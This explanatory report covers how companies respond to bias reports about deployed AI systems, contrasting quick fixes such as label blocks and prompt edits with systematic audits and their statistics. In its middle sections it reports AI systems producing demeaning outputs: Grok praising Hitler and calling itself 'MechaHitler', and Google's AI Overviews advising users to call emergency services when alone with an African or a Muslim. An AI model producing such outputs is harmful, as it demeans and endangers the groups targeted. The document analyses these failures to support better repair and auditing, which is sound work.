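# Responding to reported bias in deployed AI systems: case-by-case fixes and systematic audits

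## What a bias report is and how a company can respond

Algorithmic bias is a pattern in which an automated system works worse for people in some group, disfavours them or demeans them. A lending program that turns down one creditworthy applicant has made an error, but it is biased if it keeps turning down applicants from one group while approving nearly identical applicants from another, whether or not anyone intended that. The problem is older than modern machine learning. Between 1982 and 1986, a computer program that followed past admissions decisions at St George's Hospital Medical School in London denied entry to as many as 60 women and ethnic-minority applicants a year.

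A bias report is an account by a user, journalist or researcher of one or more biased outputs from a deployed AI system. The system's operator, the company or agency that runs it, can fix the reported failure, measure the whole system for similar failures, or do both. Measuring the whole system costs more, and it may reveal problems that nobody has reported.

### Two kinds of harm

Researchers usually divide the harm from bias into two kinds, a distinction that *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) credits to 2017 work by Barocas and colleagues. Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly deprives people of an opportunity or resource, such as a job, a loan or medical care. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) divides allocational harm into opportunity loss, such as not getting an interview, and economic loss, such as paying more for the same loan.

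Representational harm comes from how a system portrays people. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines it as referring to someone in a "negative, stereotypical, denigrating, or unfair way" because of their identity. A search engine that returns pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls" causes this harm, as did Google Photos when it labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. Leaving a group out of the results altogether also counts.

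A representational harm, such as a demeaning label, is visible in a single output, and anyone can take a screenshot of it. Allocational harms are harder to notice, because a rejected job applicant sees only the rejection and would need to know how the system treated other applicants before suspecting bias. Reports therefore probably overstate the share of representational harms, though no count confirms this. By contrast, *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of AI ethics evaluations, found more measures that bear on allocational harm (198) than on representational harm (104), with some measures in both sets.

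One system can also do both at once. Bano and Zowghi (2026), researchers at Australia's science agency CSIRO, describe a simulated recruitment exercise that tested how GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot represent software engineers. The exercise covered 300 candidate profiles for four job roles, and each model then recommended candidates. Both models favoured male profiles, especially for senior roles. When asked to draw their preferred candidates, they tended to show younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned engineers.

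### What one report establishes

A genuine report shows that a failure can happen, but not how often, to whom, or why. A screenshot of one bad answer could come from a system that fails once in a million requests or from one that fails once in ten. The cause could be too few training examples of some group, a badly chosen prediction target, a cut-off in the wrong place, or a careless instruction, and each of these needs a different repair.

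More reports help, but a simple count can mislead because some groups complain more readily than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows what an operator must know to infer a disparity from complaints. Suppose a group makes up 20% of loan applicants and 35% of the people who complain. Its share of complainants is 1.75 times its share of applicants. If its members complain as readily as everyone else when harmed, they also suffer the harm at 1.75 times the average rate.

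Now suppose members of this group complain more readily, making at most 1.25 times the average number of complaints per actual harm. Dividing 1.75 by 1.25 gives 1.4, so the group's rate of harm is still at least 1.4 times the average. The weak point is the 1.25, which someone has to estimate from other data or assume because, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, it can't be determined from complaints alone. The method also doesn't protect a group whose members rarely complain, since they may never be over-represented in the complaints even if they suffer heavy harm.

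Their procedure updates with each new report and corrects for the number of groups being tested. In tests on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, it used a fraction of the data to identify the subgroups that earlier analyses had found to fare worse. This is encouraging, although the task is harder when nobody knows the answer in advance. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) explicitly describes the same division of labour, in which individual reports are used to discover harms and aggregation makes it possible to act on them.

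### The ladder of responses

An operator that accepts a report has roughly five technical options, which the table lists from shallowest to deepest. The speeds are order-of-magnitude estimates for a company that controls its own model.

| Response | What changes | Typical speed | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block an output | A filter suppresses a word, label or image | Hours to days | Only the outputs on the block list |
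| Change a threshold or instruction | The cut-off score for a decision, or the standing instructions to a language model | Hours to days, plus testing | Every case that the cut-off or instruction governs |
| Add data and retrain | The examples from which the model learns | Weeks to months | The groups and situations in the new data, and sometimes similar ones |
| Change what the system predicts | The quantity that the model estimates | Months | Every prediction, if the old target caused the bias |
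| Withdraw the feature | The feature disappears | Hours to switch off | All of the feature's failures, along with its benefits |

Blocks and added instructions are the usual case-by-case fixes, which address the reported failure itself. New training data and a new prediction target are root-cause repairs, because they change what produces the failure. Changing a threshold is a root-cause repair if the threshold caused the failure, and a case-by-case fix otherwise.

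A company that builds on a language model usually steers it with a system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before anything the user types. Adding a line to this prompt is a quick way to address a reported bias, but the new line can itself become a source of bias. *Position is Power* (2025) examined how the same demographic information affects a model differently when it appears in the system prompt rather than in the user's message. Several parties may also add instructions in layers, which makes a bias harder to trace and repair.

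LinkedIn took the data route in response to gender bias in its name prediction algorithm, revising the algorithm with more diverse sets of names. In a well-known health care case, a program ranked patients by their predicted costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the program passed over many of them. More cost records would have made the program's cost predictions more accurate without removing the bias. Switching to a target closer to actual need almost doubled the number of Black patients the program selected.

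Time pressure pushes operators toward quick fixes such as blocking an output. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that live systems need corrections too quickly for full retraining. A company that rents its model from a supplier may be unable to retrain it at all. An operator can block an output today and retrain later, but retraining becomes easier to put off once the block has quieted the complaints.

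In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) classified what followed 1,060 AI incidents in a public repository. The most common response was a public statement by the responsible party, made in 51% of incidents. Content removal or a product recall followed in 11.4%, a design change in 10.6%, and discontinuation of a product or feature in 4.4%. Companies made nearly all of the design changes at their own discretion and without outside oversight. Microsoft permanently shut down its chatbot Tay after several failed repairs, and FaceApp dropped a "hot" filter that favoured European looks. However, Xiao and colleagues warn that similar functions sometimes return in modified form after being withdrawn.

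These percentages cover AI incidents of every kind, from car crashes to deepfakes, so they are only a loose guide to bias. In a manual review of reported incidents, Bano and Zowghi found that almost half involved diversity or inclusion. A language model did most of the classifying for the repository, and in a check it matched human coders on 87% of the actions. The repository draws mainly on news coverage and will miss repairs that companies make quietly, so the true share of design changes is probably higher than 10.6%, though it is hard to say by how much.

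### Selection rates and error gaps

Going from a report to a claim about the whole system requires measuring how the system treats different groups. The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's members who receive the favourable outcome. If a hiring program advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so for women it is 40/50, or 0.8.

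Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether intended or not. The program in the example has a ratio of exactly 0.8. If it had advanced 39 women, the ratio would be 0.78, which is below the threshold.

The rule is easy to apply but crude. With only 100 people in each group, a gap as large as 50 against 40 would arise by chance about one time in six even if the program treated men and women alike. The ratio can also hide a large disparity when most people advance. If 98 of 100 men and 90 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 0.92, which easily satisfies the rule, yet the program rejects women five times as often as men.

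The rule's legal status in the United States is also changing. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*). On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rely on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Before any final rule had appeared, the National Law Review reported that the commission's agenda projected final action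 in November 2026. Employers can still face liability for adverse impact because the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

Researchers still use 0.8 as a benchmark for the impact ratio. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that flags decisions that would probably have been different for a person of another group. The researchers then reversed every flagged decision and recalculated the ratio. On Adult, a standard dataset of census records, it rose from 0.078 to 0.449 for sex and from 0.386 to 0.582 for race, but both remained far below 0.8. The remaining gap came from apparently neutral facts, such as education and hours worked, that vary with sex and race. Even correcting every flagged decision can therefore leave most of a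 gap in place.

Error rates measure how often the decisions were wrong, which selection rates don't. If the program rejects 10 of 100 qualified men and 20 of 100 qualified women, the error rates are 10% and 20%, and the error gap is 10 percentage points. Often nobody knows who was qualified, so an auditor with a list of who advanced can calculate selection rates but not the error gap.

Whether a system appears biased also depends on which error is measured. COMPAS is a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it was biased because Black defendants had a higher false positive rate, meaning that a larger share of those who did not reoffend had received high risk scores. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same chance of reoffending in each group. Both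 claims can be true of the same system. Suppose that in both group A and group B, 60% of people with high scores and 20% of people with low scores reoffend. If half of group A and a fifth of group B have high scores, the false positive rate is 33% in A and 11% in B. A bias audit, which is a planned measurement of how a system treats defined groups, therefore needs a stated standard as well as a stated method.

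### What different auditors can see

Internal auditors work for the operator and can inspect the training data, the model and the logs (white-box access), so they have the best chance of finding out why a failure occurs. The operator decides whether to share their findings with anyone else. Xiao and colleagues found that companies report such reviews inconsistently, and seldom in full unless outsiders press them.

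A commissioned auditor is an outside firm that the operator hires. It typically gets grey-box access: documentation, evaluation protocols and tests under controlled conditions. It sees more than the public does, but the operator can limit the audit's scope.

Independent auditors, such as academics, journalists and civil society groups, mostly have black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and study the outputs. They can publish what they like and establish that a disparity exists, but they usually have to guess at its cause. Regulators are also outside the company, but they may obtain internal documents or logs.

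Ordinary users have the least access to an AI system, seeing only one exchange at a time, but they encounter situations that no auditor thought to test. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites earlier studies in which everyday users raised harms that audits had missed. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that no single actor sees all of a complex system.

### Four positions

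People who agree that a reported bias is real still disagree about what the operator should do next. Four positions recur:

- Fix each failure as people report it, because the harm is already known and a repair can be quick.
- Audit the system on a schedule, because complaints reveal only some of its failures.
- Widen the coverage of the tests, meaning the groups, languages, tasks and situations in them, and write benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) together with the people affected.
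- Turn every report into a regression test, which the operator keeps and reruns on each new version of the system.

An operator could do all four, but they draw on the same staff and budget. The choice among them depends largely on facts: which failures reports and audits each find, whether a repair also fixes failures that nobody reported, how long repairs keep working and audit results stay accurate as the system and its users change, and whether laws and settlements lead to real repairs or mostly to paperwork.

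## The case for fixing each reported failure

People who favour fixing each failure as it comes in argue mainly from urgency. Someone who reports a biased output has often just been harmed by it, and other users will keep running into the same failure until the operator changes something. If a failure affects 100 people a day, delaying a quick fix until a three-month study is finished means roughly 9,000 more cases.

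A narrow change is also easy to check. Anyone can search for a blocked word and see whether it still returns results, but showing that a system treats two groups alike requires a sample, a standard and often data that only the operator has. The claim is that an operator that knows of a serious harm should fix it without waiting to understand the whole system, not that audits are useless.

### What users find by accident

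Ordinary use also reveals failures that no test plan covered. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected 15 cases in which users noticed and investigated a harmful pattern in a system they used in daily life, from image search to credit cards. They call this everyday algorithm auditing. Typically, a user comes across a failure and tells others, some of whom form and test theories about it. Sometimes the company responds.

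One product team spent many months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning system, but learned only after release that the system also labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". The team had looked only for the biases it had thought of. A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was addressed to people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. A planned test would probably not have included that sentence. Shen and colleagues note that auditors may lack the cultural background to recognise a failure, and that some failures arise only in settings that are difficult to simulate.

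Users can notice bias without understanding the algorithm. Guests on Booking.com who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question discovered that the site still calculated an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. The company later lowered the minimum to 1 and let guests choose the overall score themselves.

However, the 15 cases come from searches of news and social media, so we can't use them to estimate how many user reports are wrong or have no effect. The attention a report gets is also a poor guide to whether it is true. Business owners suspected Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They filed close to 700 lawsuits, none of them successful, and never proved the bias. The Booking.com guests had proof but got little publicity. An operator that fixes whichever problems get the most attention will therefore get some of its priorities wrong.

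Case-by-case fixing works best when a single output is enough to justify a remedy. Shen and colleagues call this instance-based auditing and distinguish it from comparison-based auditing, in which someone must first show a statistical pattern. For example, when the researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name and saw advertisements about arrest records, she had to search for many other names before she could say whether the advertising discriminated.

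A case-by-case fix works well when even a single output is intolerable, because a screenshot of the output shows exactly what has to stop and the acceptable rate is close to zero. It works poorly for a gap in loan approvals, where there is no one rejection letter to block. Shen and colleagues' main example of an instance-based failure comes from Google Photos.

### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

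Google released its Photos app in May 2015. The app recognises what is in a picture, so users can search their photos for "dog" or "beach". In late June, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that the app had labelled photos of him and a friend as "gorillas". He asked Google on Twitter what sample images it had used to get such a result.

Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*. An executive announced that the app would stop applying the label. He also promised longer-term work on which words to be careful about in photos of people and on how well the software recognised dark-skinned faces.

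Two former Google employees later told The New York Times that the failure occurred because the company had put too few photos of Black people into the training data and had asked too few employees to try the feature before release (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023).

In 2018 WIRED tested the app on more than 40,000 images of animals. According to *Google's solution to accidental algorithmic racism* (The Guardian, 2018), searches for pandas, poodles, baboons, gibbons and orangutans worked, but searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys found nothing. Google confirmed that it had removed those terms because of the 2015 incident.

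In the same test, Google Assistant and Cloud Vision, an image-recognition service that Google sells to businesses, identified gorillas. So Google had software that could recognise the animal but chose not to use the label in its consumer app. Flickr made nearly the same mistake in 2015, when it labelled a Black man "ape", and it too apparently dropped the word.

The New York Times ran its own test in 2023, with 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects:

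| Product | Search for gorillas | Other animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Photos | Nothing | Found cats, kangaroos and most others, but no baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys |
| Apple Photos | Only pictures containing the written word, such as a roll of Gorilla Tape | Found most animals, but few primates |
| Amazon Photos | A mixture of primates | Returned results for every search, but too many |
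| Microsoft OneDrive | Nothing | Found no animals at all |

Lemurs were the only primates that Google's and Apple's apps both recognised. Microsoft's failure to find gorillas probably wasn't due to caution about race, since its search couldn't find cats either. Apple declined to comment. Google's spokesman said the company had stopped its app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

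Google's block seems to have widened between the two tests. The app could find baboons and orangutans in 2018 but not in 2023. The second test was tiny, so a few misses could be ordinary errors, but the spokesman's reference to any monkey or ape is consistent with a wider block.

The app's behavior in 2026 is less clear, because the 2023 test appears to be the latest published test of the gorilla search. Photos now offers both the classic search and Ask Photos, which uses Google's Gemini model to answer questions in ordinary language. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that Ask Photos struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. The old block could be the cause, or Ask Photos may just search poorly, since users also complain that it can't find text in their pictures.

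Google Photos still seems to block some words. In August 2026, a user reported that both kinds of search returned nothing for "weed" or "cannabis" but brought up the expected photos for "hemp" (Android Authority, *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures*, 2026).

Removing the label met Google's most urgent need, because an app that never uses a label can't apply it to a person. The app had stopped applying it to people within days of Alciné's report.

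Users lost a function in exchange, which was minor for most of them but would matter more to someone who photographs primates for a living. The New York Times found an iPhone owner who complained in 2019 that the software couldn't find monkeys in their photos.

Blocking the label did not fix the classifier's confusion between Black people and gorillas, because the block acts only after the classifier has decided what it sees. Google says it has since improved the technology by working with experts and diversifying its image datasets. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision professor at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people but feared the damage to their reputations if they were wrong. The New York Times observed that Google never let users judge the improvement. While the label is blocked, outsiders can't measure how often the app would still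 misapply it.

### A thermometer labelled as a gun

Operators can also keep a label but have the system apply it less readily. In April 2020 the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch gave Google's Cloud Vision service two similar pictures of people with hand-held thermometers, which became common during the pandemic. The service labelled the thermometer a "gun" in the picture of a dark-skinned person and an "electronic device" in the picture of a light-skinned one.

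Kayser-Bril's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* describes a second test with a single picture of a dark-skinned hand. The service returned "gun" for the original picture and "monocular" after the testers laid a salmon-coloured tint over the hand. These results date from April 3, and the "gun" label was gone by April 6.

Google apologised and said it had adjusted the confidence scores. A classifier of this kind scores each possible label, and the service displays the labels that score high enough. Requiring a higher score for "gun" removes many false alarms at once, but the service will also miss more real guns, which matters to a customer who uses it to look for weapons.

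A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily close a gap between groups. Suppose dark skin adds 0.2 to the "gun" score of whatever a person is holding. With a threshold of 0.5, harmless objects that would otherwise score between 0.3 and 0.5 are labelled guns only when a dark-skinned person holds them. With a threshold of 0.8, the same happens to objects that would otherwise score between 0.6 and 0.8. Few thermometers score that high, so the error affects far fewer people, but they are still the people with dark skin.

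Whether the service had such a gap is uncertain. Google found mislabelled objects across a range of skin tones and "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". Agathe Balayn, then a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology, tried several images and thought the service might be inaccurate without being statistically biased. The tinted hand is some evidence of a gap, but it is one picture, and a tint changes brightness and contrast as well as apparent skin colour. Still, Google didn't have to settle the question before acting, because a thermometer labelled as a gun is an error worth fixing whatever the holder's skin colour.

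Even a quick fix cannot prevent harm that occurred before the complaint. Deborah Raji, then at New York University's AI Now Institute, told Kayser-Bril that by the time someone complains, the model has already harmed many others. She noted that schools, concert halls and supermarkets in the United States use weapon-recognition tools, most of them similar to Google's.

### Editing a chatbot's instructions

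For a chatbot, the corresponding quick fix is to edit the system prompt. Elon Musk's company xAI did this with Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. In early July 2025, xAI had added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users spread screenshots, and xAI deleted posts and removed the line. Outsiders could see the edit because xAI publishes Grok's instructions.

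On July 12, xAI apologised and gave a different explanation. It said that for 16 hours, a software update had reactivated old instructions not to worry about offending people and to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering. According to xAI, this led Grok to echo extremist users. If that account is right, the first edit removed a line that may have contributed but wasn't the main cause.

Users who asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname sometimes got the answer "Hitler", because the model searched the web and found jokes about the earlier incident. On July 15 xAI said it had changed the instructions again. xAI made each edit quickly, but it was working out the cause in public, one report at a time. A new instruction can also overcorrect, as happened with Google's Gemini image generator in 2024.

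The argument that a narrow fix is easy to check is weaker for language models. In August 2026 a Reddit user noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, treated being alone with members of certain groups as an emergency. Tangermann and Christian reproduced the failure on August 20 and described it in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (2026). For the search "I'm alone with an African", the answer advised users who felt unsafe to lock the door and call emergency services. AI Overviews gave similar advice about being alone with an Indian.

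In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, the information-retrieval researcher Mitra (2026) reports that he got a comparable answer about a Muslim, but not when he replaced "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu". He adds that other users did report harmful answers about other religions and identities. He explains that Google's results probably vary with the place, the time and the user, and that the model's answers may also be partly random.

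Google had corrected the answers by August 25, according to Fraga's *Google corrige busca com IA após respostas associarem muçulmanos e nacionalidades* (2026). Two days later, the accusations had spread across the French media. The Euronews headline *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) suggests that the example there was a different pair of nationalities. The answers reported in France may well date from before the correction.

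Confirming such a repair is much more work than confirming that an app no longer finds gorillas. An unbiased answer to one search could be luck, so a tester would have to repeat each query many times, for dozens of nationalities and religions, in several wordings and languages, which amounts to a small audit. The tester also couldn't tell from the answers alone whether Google had changed an instruction, added a filter or stopped generating answers to searches of this kind.

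### Does a block only hide the problem?

Critics object that these fixes remove the evidence of a problem without addressing its cause. After Safiya Noble published an article in 2012 about the pornographic sites Google returned for "Black girls", those sites quietly disappeared from the results for that search. Later reporting by The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, indicated that Google hadn't fixed the underlying issue.

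The photo-labelling failures also kept returning in new forms. A later AlgorithmWatch article by Kayser-Bril, *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, describes tests in which Cloud Vision labelled dark-skinned cartoon characters as "Mammal". In most of the cartoons tested, darkening a character's skin was enough to make Cloud Vision label a human as an animal. Kayser-Bril concludes that Google had not yet addressed the root cause, but acknowledges that nobody can identify the precise cause without an independent audit.

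Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, told The New York Times that she had supported removing the gorilla label, "at least for a while", because people seldom need it and a mistake perpetuates a harmful stereotype. She added that even a glitch that affects one user in a billion will show up at Google's scale.

Her argument is stronger than it may seem, because retraining makes an error rarer but can't guarantee that it never happens. Google Photos has more than 1.5 billion monthly users. If one in a million of them got an insulting label, that would be more than 1,500 people. Such a low rate is also hard to verify. If a tester sees no errors in n independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one photo in a million gets the label wrongly, Google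 would need to test about three million photos of people from the affected group without a mistake.

A more selective block wouldn't have been safe either. Google could have suppressed the word only in pictures that contain people, so that the search still worked for photos from the zoo. But that rule depends on the software detecting people, which it had apparently failed to do in Alciné's photos.

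Rushing to collect better training data can also go wrong. In 2019 Google set out to add more dark-skinned people to the data behind a face-recognition feature for Android phones, and the contractors it hired to scan faces reportedly targeted homeless people and students. Blocking the worst output gives developers time to collect better data properly.

So it can be right to suppress a label that causes grave insult, and if few people need the label, it can stay right for a long time. This defence is weaker when the lost function is more valuable. It also assumes that somebody is using the time to work on the cause, and Mitchell's "for a while" had lasted eight years when the New York Times ran its test.

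### Signs of a deeper repair

An operator that is working on the cause can show this without lifting the block. It can explain what went wrong, as Google's former employees did about the training photos, and what it has changed since. It can also keep running the unblocked classifier internally on a test collection and publish how often it applies the blocked label to photos of people, by skin tone.

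The dangerous step in the Photos case was failing to recognise a Black person as a person. Outsiders can also test how often that happens by running ordinary searches for people, even with the gorilla label still off. If the app misses dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned ones, the repair isn't finished, regardless of what a search for apes returns. A good repair should also visibly improve the company's other products, especially those built on similar data.

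Finally, the operator can state what result would let it restore the label, so that a temporary measure doesn't become permanent by neglect. Google has said little publicly about any of this beyond its statement about experts and more diverse data.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Google's Nest home-security camera. Years after the Photos incident, internal testers found that the camera mistook some Black people for animals, a person familiar with the matter told The New York Times. Google's products were evidently still prone to this error, but this time the company found and fixed it before releasing the feature to customers. Its testing in 2015 had failed to catch the problem before release.

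## The case for systematic audits

Google's testers caught the Nest camera's error before release because they went looking for it. Advocates of systematic audits want operators to look for such errors routinely. They argue that an operator that relies on complaints hears only about failures that somebody noticed, knew where to report and got taken seriously.

An operator that ranks problems by the number of complaints can get the order wrong. Suppose a system harms 1,000 people in one group and 2,000 in another. In the first group, half of the people harmed notice and a tenth of those complain, which makes 50 complaints. In the second group, a tenth notice and a twentieth of those complain, which makes 10, so the operator receives five times as many complaints about the problem that harms fewer people.

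A woman who suspects that a hiring program is biased may be unable to show that the bias affected her. If the program rejects 50 of 100 men and 60 of 100 equally qualified women, ten women miss out on an interview because of the gap, but none of the 60 rejected women can tell whether she is one of the ten.

### The steps of an audit

An audit of such a hiring program might go like this:

1. Scope: the auditor names the program, its version and the people it is used on, for example everyone who applied for an office job in the past year.
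2. Groups: the auditor chooses the groups, and any combinations of them, before seeing results. Someone who chooses afterwards can pick the groups that look best or worst.
3. Metric: the auditor picks selection rates, error rates or another measure, depending on which mistakes do the most harm.
4. Data: the auditor collects past decisions or writes test applications, with enough cases from each group.
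5. Test: the auditor calculates the gap and how easily chance alone could have produced it.
6. Threshold: the auditor compares the gap with a limit fixed in advance.
7. Report: the auditor states the gap, its margin of error, the size of every group and the smallest gap that the audit could reliably have detected.
8. Repair: the company looks for the cause and changes the program.
9. Re-test: the auditor measures again on new cases, because a repair tuned to the old ones may not work on others.

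*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) groups audit work into four stages: discovering possible harms, identifying a standard, measuring performance and communicating the results. The stages don't include repair, which is up to the operator. The paper also lists direct reports from affected people as one way to discover what to audit, so an auditor has good reason to read the complaints first.

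In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) advise auditors to define the target population first, which is usually everyone the model will make predictions about. An auditor who can't sample that population at random should limit any conclusions to the people sampled. Singh, Xia and colleagues suggest setting the disparity threshold at the level that existed before the system was deployed, such as the gap under ordinary medical practice.

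The burden of proof also matters. An outside auditor typically presumes that the system is fair and looks for evidence strong enough to overturn this. A small audit rarely produces such evidence, so it favours the operator. Singh and colleagues note that internal auditors might prefer to presume that the model is unfair, so that strong enough evidence would let them conclude that it is fair. Under that presumption, too little data counts against the system.

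Audit results close to the threshold can also change with the numerical settings used to run the model, such as the precision of the arithmetic. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), researchers ran the same models under different settings. Of the 17 pass-fail verdicts where the margin of error included the threshold of 0.05, 6 changed. None of the 43 clearer verdicts did. An auditor who finds a gap just under the threshold should therefore call the result unsettled.

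### Past records and matched pairs

One of the two main ways auditors get data is a record-based audit, in which they analyse decisions the system has already made about real people. This shows what happened to those people, but not why. If the system advances fewer women, the cause might be its use of sex or of something correlated with sex, or a real difference in qualifications.

In a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that are identical except for a name or another sign of group membership. If the results differ consistently, the altered detail must be the cause. The method is popular with outsiders because it requires neither the operator's records nor its permission. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public systems, 21 of which looked mainly at discrimination. The methods included automated queries, programs that impersonate users, and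 paying real users to run tests.

Testing pairs also takes fewer cases than comparing unrelated applicants. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs, each with one man and one woman, and the program treats both applicants alike in 940 of them. In the other 60, it advances only the man 42 times and only the woman 18 times. An unbiased program would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.3% of the time. The selection rates for men and women differ by only 2.4 percentage points. Detecting that gap reliably with unrelated applicants would take roughly 6,800 per group if about half of them advance.

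A paired test measures only the effect of the altered detail, but people from different groups also tend to differ in their schools, addresses and career breaks, and a program can penalise those too. Kusner and Loftus (2020) warn in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that such experiments can underestimate discrimination because few aspects of identity are as easy to change as a name.

A system can also do well in a paired test because it is useless. A program that gives every résumé seven out of ten, for example, treats all groups alike but is no help in deciding whom to hire. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight AI platforms used for screening résumés. Using matched fictitious résumés, Webster found bias that varied with the job and with the combination of race and gender. Webster then submitted résumés that didn't suit the job and others that manipulated keywords. Several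 models that had looked relatively unbiased couldn't tell relevant experience from irrelevant.

Random variation causes the opposite problem. Webster cites an earlier audit of two personality-prediction tools whose scores shifted when only the résumé's file format changed. Such a tool can give identical applications different scores, so an auditor should also submit identical pairs and measure how much their scores differ.

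### How many people an audit needs

An auditor has to decide how large a gap is worth detecting and how often to tolerate each kind of mistake. The usual choices are 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. With equal groups, the formula that Singh and colleagues give for comparing selection rates of 50% and 40% works out as follows:

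people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket measures how much individual outcomes vary. The denominator is the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. With only 100 people in each group, the auditor would miss the gap about seven times in ten.

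Error rates are more demanding because only some people count. To find out how often a program rejects qualified applicants, the auditor has to set aside everyone who was unqualified. The table shows how the requirement grows, at the same significance and power:

| What the auditor wants to detect | People needed per group |
| --- | --- |
| Selection rates of 50% against 40% | 385 |
| Selection rates of 50% against 45% | 1,562 |
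| Wrongful rejection rates of 20% against 10%, if one applicant in five is qualified | 985 |
| Selection rates of 50% against 40%, as one of 20 comparisons | 732 |

The last row includes a correction for multiple comparisons. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a perfectly fair system, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction, described in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests has to meet a level of 0.25%. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% or less.

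Combining subgroups quickly increases the number of comparisons. Seven ethnic groups and three age bands make 21 combinations, which gives 20 comparisons if one combination is the reference group. At 732 people per combination, the audit needs 15,372 people, whereas a single comparison needs 770 in total. If the smallest combination makes up 2% of applicants, an auditor sampling at random would need about 36,600 applicants to get enough of its members. Sampling each combination separately requires far fewer applicants, but the auditor must know who belongs to which group.

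Auditing traits such as race and gender only separately is also risky. Webster cites a large experiment in which several leading language models gave female candidates higher scores and Black male candidates lower ones. An auditor who looked only at race would average the scores of Black men and Black women and could miss much of the penalty against Black men. Bandy concluded that auditors should pay more attention to discrimination based on combined identities.

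The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The auditor ranks the p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce each result, from smallest to largest. With 20 groups and a 5% limit, the threshold is 0.0025 for the smallest p-value, 0.005 for the second, 0.0075 for the third and so on. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold, then flags that group and every group with a smaller p-value.

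Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Benjamini-Hochberg flags three groups, while Bonferroni flags one. Real subgroups often overlap, as when an auditor checks women, Black applicants and Black women. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) proved that Benjamini-Hochberg still works for overlapping groups if the outcome is yes or no and the sample is large.

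No statistical correction helps when a group is too small. If a program rejects half of all applicants, it would reject all four members of a group by chance about 6% of the time. Even if it rejected all four, an auditor testing at the 5% significance level could not show that the program disadvantages the group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates what share of a group would have to be rejected before the result counts as evidence.

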